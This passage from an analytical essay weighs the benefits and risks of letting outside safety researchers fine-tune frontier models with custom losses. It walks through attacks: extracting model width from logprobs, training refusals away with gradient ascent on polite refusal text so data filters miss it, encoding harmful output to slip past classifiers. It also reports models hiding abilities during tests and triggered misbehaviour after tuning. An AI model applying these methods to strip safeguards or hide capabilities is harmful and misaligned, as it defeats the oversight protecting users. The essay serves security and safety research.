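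A summary chart lists, for each research area, the forms of access that are essential for at least some worthwhile projects. Custom losses appear under three of the four areas. Judging by the discussion, these three are alignment, evaluation and robustness. Interpretability researchers mostly wanted to read and change weights and activations.

Bucknall and Trager recommend more limited access. They say a research API should offer supervised fine-tuning "at a minimum", with more flexible options for trusted researchers who can show they need them. They leave out access to activations, which they considered too sensitive and useful only for methods that were still immature. A company could therefore meet the minimum with a service that allows relearning tests but not NPO, and nothing in the core recommendations would allow RMU or representation rerouting.

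Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determines which projects they take on. One wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI's API didn't allow. The same person couldn't find out whether OpenAI's service changed the model's weights or only trained a "soft prompt", a set of learned vectors placed before the user's text.

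No one mentions a custom loss in the published interview excerpts. The closest idea came from a researcher who edits facts stored in models. The researcher imagined sending a service a question, the current answer, the desired answer and an optimization algorithm to run on chosen parts of the model. The researcher would not need to see the weights, but pointed out that the service would reveal how many layers the model has.

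A survey like this can show that some safety research needs custom losses, but not how much of it does. Published papers only show what researchers were able to do, and in 2023 only people with a model's weights could write their own loss. The sample also leans towards companies, since it starts from papers by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture and adds papers that cite them. Company researchers wrote 37 of the 66 papers. There are only seven robustness papers, so each one changes that area's percentages by 14 points.

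Bucknall and Trager's survey probably understates today's demand for custom losses, because they stopped collecting papers in April 2023, about a year before RMU, NPO and representation rerouting appeared. But the interviewees' main reason for needing closed models has weakened. Seven of them mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, and one said that open models of around 20 billion parameters struggled to keep track of what "x" and "y" stood for in a conversation. The best open-weight models now trail the frontier by months, and several companies let researchers write losses for these models.

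The blog post *AI labs can boost external safety research* suggests that labs share access to fine-tuning, logprobs, activations and versions of their models without refusals, but it too omits custom losses. It reports that Anthropic had given fine-tuning or deep access to only one outside researcher.

### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, without defining the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels (AL) and match each to a standard that the Code mentions:

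| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompt it and read its answers and raw reasoning; use checkpoints and versions without refusals | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also read logprobs, change how the model samples, see the safety classifiers' responses, and fine-tune on their own data | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also read and change activations, read gradients, and fine-tune with a custom loss | More innovative |

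The levels also cover information about the model and the time allowed for testing. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the least a company can offer under the Code. Custom losses are in the top level, which companies can choose to offer to reduce the risk that a model hides abilities during a test.

The general case for AL3 is strong. In several studies of open-weight models, including the comparison by Che and colleagues, tampering with weights or activations exposed abilities that prompting missed. No outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model. There is little evidence for custom losses specifically. Charnock and colleagues cite two earlier works, one by Bucknall and Trager, but no experiment in which a custom loss revealed a dangerous ability that ordinary fine-tuning had missed. Relearning tests use plain cross-entropy, so they need only AL2.

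People developing new safety methods need custom losses most, but neither the levels nor the Code's rules on evaluators were written for them. A university group that wants to test an unlearning loss on a frontier model, for example, isn't evaluating that model for release.

The levels also group together losses that need very different access. An evaluator at AL2 can already read logprobs and train on chosen text. To run NPO, the evaluator would only need a service that also accepts a coefficient for each token, and that service would return nothing that AL2 doesn't already provide. RMU needs activations, which do belong in AL3. A company that finds AL3 too risky could still offer custom losses on outputs.

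Limited time may be as much of an obstacle as limited access. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Custom losses need many tuning runs, and each run would take much longer on a frontier model than on a small one.

Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 "clearly within reach" and classed it as the state of the art partly because OpenAI had offered fine-tuning and logprobs. Four months later OpenAI announced that it was phasing out fine-tuning, so one of their main precedents is going away.

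### Using a model or studying it

Some people who want more access for outsiders don't see fine-tuning as a priority. In July 2026, Cleo Nardo argued in the LessWrong post *Model access for third-parties* that the gap between what lab employees and outside safety researchers can use might soon become very large. Nardo ranked five causes by expected severity. The first four were that labs might never release their best models, release them late, restrict them with safeguards or price them out of reach. The last was that outsiders can't fine-tune the models for their own work. Nardo didn't expect this to "bite hard", because labs already train their models to do well on internal tasks, and those skills should carry over to most of what outsiders do.

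One commenter on the post distinguished using AI to speed up research from studying AI systems, and argued that services that allow fine-tuning or expose a model's internals matter much more for studying them. The commenter considered access for studying AI systems about as important as access for speeding up research. Nardo told another commenter that the post was mostly about using models, so Nardo and the first commenter don't really disagree.

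Work on custom losses is a way of studying models. Nardo suggests that outsiders who find a model weak at their kind of work should build benchmarks and training tasks for the labs to improve on. That could make a model better at policy analysis, for example, but it can't show whether an unlearning loss removes knowledge from the model's weights.

The reply also predicts that access will become easier to grant. As models become more dangerous, companies will want to rely less on trusting their own staff, so they will build fine-tuning services that are safe even if a user is hostile. They could then open the same services to outsiders. According to the reply, the total risk wouldn't rise much if there were a fifth as many outside users as employees with access, though such a service could still leak trade secrets. The risk estimate assumes that an outsider is about as trustworthy as an employee.

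It is hard to know how much access outsiders already have, because a lab could have let somebody run custom losses privately. Someone at METR, which evaluates frontier models, wrote in the same discussion that METR had not publicly described its access beyond the models whose evaluations it had published. LessWrong's *Third-party model access* (2026), an index page the forum has since set up, lists ten open questions, including which organizations should get access first.

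### What a free choice of loss adds to the risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), tries to rate the security risks of each kind of access. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which would itself have to grant such access, supported the project.

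Hurel and colleagues consider "write" access, which includes fine-tuning, changing activations and altering safety controls, the riskiest kind. They rate it high on four of eight risks: someone could manipulate the model, bypass its safeguards, use it as a weapon, or keep access after the agreed period. They rate prompting alone high only for bypassing safeguards.

The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative. They also put fine-tuning with a fixed loss in the same row as editing the weights directly, so a company can't use them to judge how much more dangerous a custom loss would be. The added danger depends on what customers could already do with a fixed menu of losses.

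### Leaking the architecture or the weights

A custom loss on outputs uses logprobs, which can reveal a model's width, the number of entries in each activation. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 attack on commercial models that worked this way. The last layer of a language model computes token scores by multiplying the final activation by a fixed matrix. If activations have two entries and the vocabulary has four tokens, every possible list of scores is a combination of the same two lists.

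Suppose one prompt gives the scores (1, 2, 0, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1, 3). A third prompt might give (2, 5, 1, 5), which is twice the first list plus the second. Once every new list turns out to be a combination of two earlier ones, the attacker knows that the width is two. For a model with a width of 4,096, the attacker needs a little over 4,096 lists. (Logprobs differ from scores only by a constant for each prompt, which the attacker can cancel by subtraction.)

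This is a risk of showing logprobs to anyone, whether or not they can train the model. A company could reduce it by limiting how many tokens a user can name at each position and how many prompts they can send.

Losses on activations are riskier for the company. Returning an activation immediately reveals the width, and it may also help an attacker work out weights. In the earlier two-weight model, an input of 1 gives a hidden value of 2 and an output of 6. An attacker who sees only the output learns that the two weights multiply to 6, but seeing the hidden value as well shows that they are 2 and 3. So a logprob-only interface, which rules out activation losses, also helps keep the weights secret.

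Layers in real models are far more complicated, and a service could return activations from only one or two of them. Even so, Bucknall and Trager say that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty", though they don't demonstrate this on a large model.

One answer is to run the researcher's loss on the company's servers, so that activations never leave them. NDIF already does something similar for open-weight models. Bucknall and Trager describe a related proposal from OpenMined, in which an outsider writes code against a mock version of a system and the owner runs it on the real one. A researcher could develop a rerouting loss on an open-weight model and then send the code to a company.

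The company would still have to be careful about what it sends back, because a user could define a loss equal to a single activation and read that activation from the reported loss. Returning only test scores for the finished model would be safest, but it would make a faulty loss much harder to debug.

Hurel and colleagues also recommend environments that don't let users export anything. A LoRA adapter is useless without the original weights, but the sizes of its matrices reveal the model's width and often its number of layers. Keeping adapters on the server hides this, but also prevents sceptics from examining a tuned model on their own hardware. They could still run relearning tests if the company let them train the tuned model further.

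The best evidence for keeping weights on the server is the leak of Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that protecting a training API is much easier than stopping people from misusing weights they hold, but says it is unclear whether providers can detect covert harmful fine-tuning.

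### Training safeguards away

A customer can remove a model's refusals without a custom loss, as Qi and colleagues did with ordinary cross-entropy in six gradient steps. A custom loss could help an attacker preserve the model's capabilities while removing its refusals, for example by adding a KL penalty on ordinary text. This advantage is probably small, because an attacker limited to a fixed menu of losses could get much of the same effect by adding the model's own answers to ordinary questions to the training data.

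Companies can keep some safeguards outside the model, where training jobs can't change them. For example, fine-tuning the model doesn't alter a separate classifier that checks prompts and answers. But someone could train the model to write harmful answers in a code that the classifier doesn't recognize. Companies can also restore safeguards inside the model after each job. McKinney and colleagues did this by re-applying an unlearning update, which they tested against ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. A user who chooses the loss could aim for weights that become harmful once the company adds its update, although that would be hard without knowing the update.

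Neither safeguard suits research on safeguards. A group studying circuit breakers has to see how the model behaves without a classifier, and a group studying emergent misalignment produces misaligned models on purpose. Sandboxed fine-tuning, which Hurel and colleagues suggest, seems better for such projects. The tuned model would stay in a sealed environment where only the approved group could query it. The company would then need to control who can use a harmful model and for how long, rather than prevent anyone from making one.

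### Jobs that data moderation can't judge

Choosing the loss matters most for moderation. A provider with a fixed menu can screen the training data, because supervised fine-tuning always makes the supplied answers more likely. With a custom loss, the same text can have the opposite effect:

| Training text | If training makes it more likely | If training makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a dangerous virus | The model learns the instructions | The model unlearns them |
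| "Sorry, I can't help with that", after a harmful request | The model refuses more | The model stops refusing |

A filter that checks only the text gets both entries in the last column wrong. It blocks a researcher who is trying to remove hazardous knowledge and lets through an attacker whose data consists entirely of polite refusals.

The attack also speeds up as it works, because gradient ascent pushes harder as a text becomes less likely.

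Fixed menus of losses carry some of this risk too. In DPO, a customer can label the refusal as the worse answer and a harmless "Sure, I can help with that" as the better one. Data moderation can also miss harmful training text that doesn't look harmful. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for instance, accepted the insecure code that produced emergent misalignment.

With a programmable API, the provider's server receives a coefficient for every token along with the text. A provider could therefore screen each text together with whether training makes it more or less likely. The coefficients take little space to store. A small experiment with 10 million training tokens produces about 40 megabytes of them at four bytes each.

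Interpreting the record is harder, because legitimate losses sometimes make refusals less likely too. Suppose a researcher uses a reverse KL penalty to keep a model close to its original behaviour, and fine-tuning has raised the probability of "Sorry" from 0.9 to 0.95. The penalty then gives "Sorry" a coefficient of log(0.95/0.9) ≈ 0.05, which lowers its probability, as an attacker would want. A reviewer would have to look at the total effect over the whole job.

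Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing sessions, and Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails of who did what. Both practices are common in other industries, so companies can run them, but a reviewer may not be able to recognize a harmful training job from its log.

### Auditing the tuned model

After every job, the provider could also automatically test the original and tuned models on harmful requests, questions about hazardous knowledge and ordinary questions, and withhold any tuned model that had changed in a worrying way. This works for any loss, including one the provider has never seen.

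An audit with standard questions can miss a lot. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data did well on the usual test questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training data. The researchers found this because they knew what that data looked like. A provider knows this too, so it should catch more than a standard test does if it writes its audit questions from the job's log. It might still miss a trigger that the user designed to be unlike anything an auditor would try.

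False alarms would be a problem on a service open to everyone. Suppose one job in 1,000 is malicious, and an audit catches 90% of malicious jobs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would flag 90 malicious ones and 999 harmless ones, so about one flagged job in 12 would be malicious. On a research programme with 200 jobs a year, the same audit would raise about two false alarms, few enough for a person to investigate each one.

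Safety research would also trigger the audit deliberately. A relearning test, for example, is meant to bring back hazardous knowledge. Researchers could declare in advance how they expect a job to change the model, and the reviewer could then look for undeclared changes.

### Vetting the users

These measures all work better with a small number of trusted users. Bucknall and Trager propose giving more sensitive access only to researchers who have earned more trust, possibly under confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research would decide on each project. Hurel and colleagues add security screening of staff, a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins, and credentials that expire automatically.

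Companies already give selected outsiders some access to sensitive systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers in the UK and US several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of how their safeguards work, so that the testers could find weaknesses. METR has said that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for testing before release. These arrangements only involved testing models and classifiers, and a group that wanted to train a frontier model with its own loss would be asking for more access.

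Vetting also takes up company staff time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle each outside evaluation. Bucknall and Trager accept that researchers who rely on confidential details of a model may be unable to publish everything, which is a serious drawback for work meant to let others check a safety method.

The most careful researchers might not get access, either. Nardo points out that when Anthropic first gave selected organizations access to its Mythos model, it chose ones that run critical computer infrastructure, so a small safety group would have been left out even if it had excellent security. Bucknall and Trager's independent board would also have to decide who counts as a researcher, and they offer no criteria for doing so.
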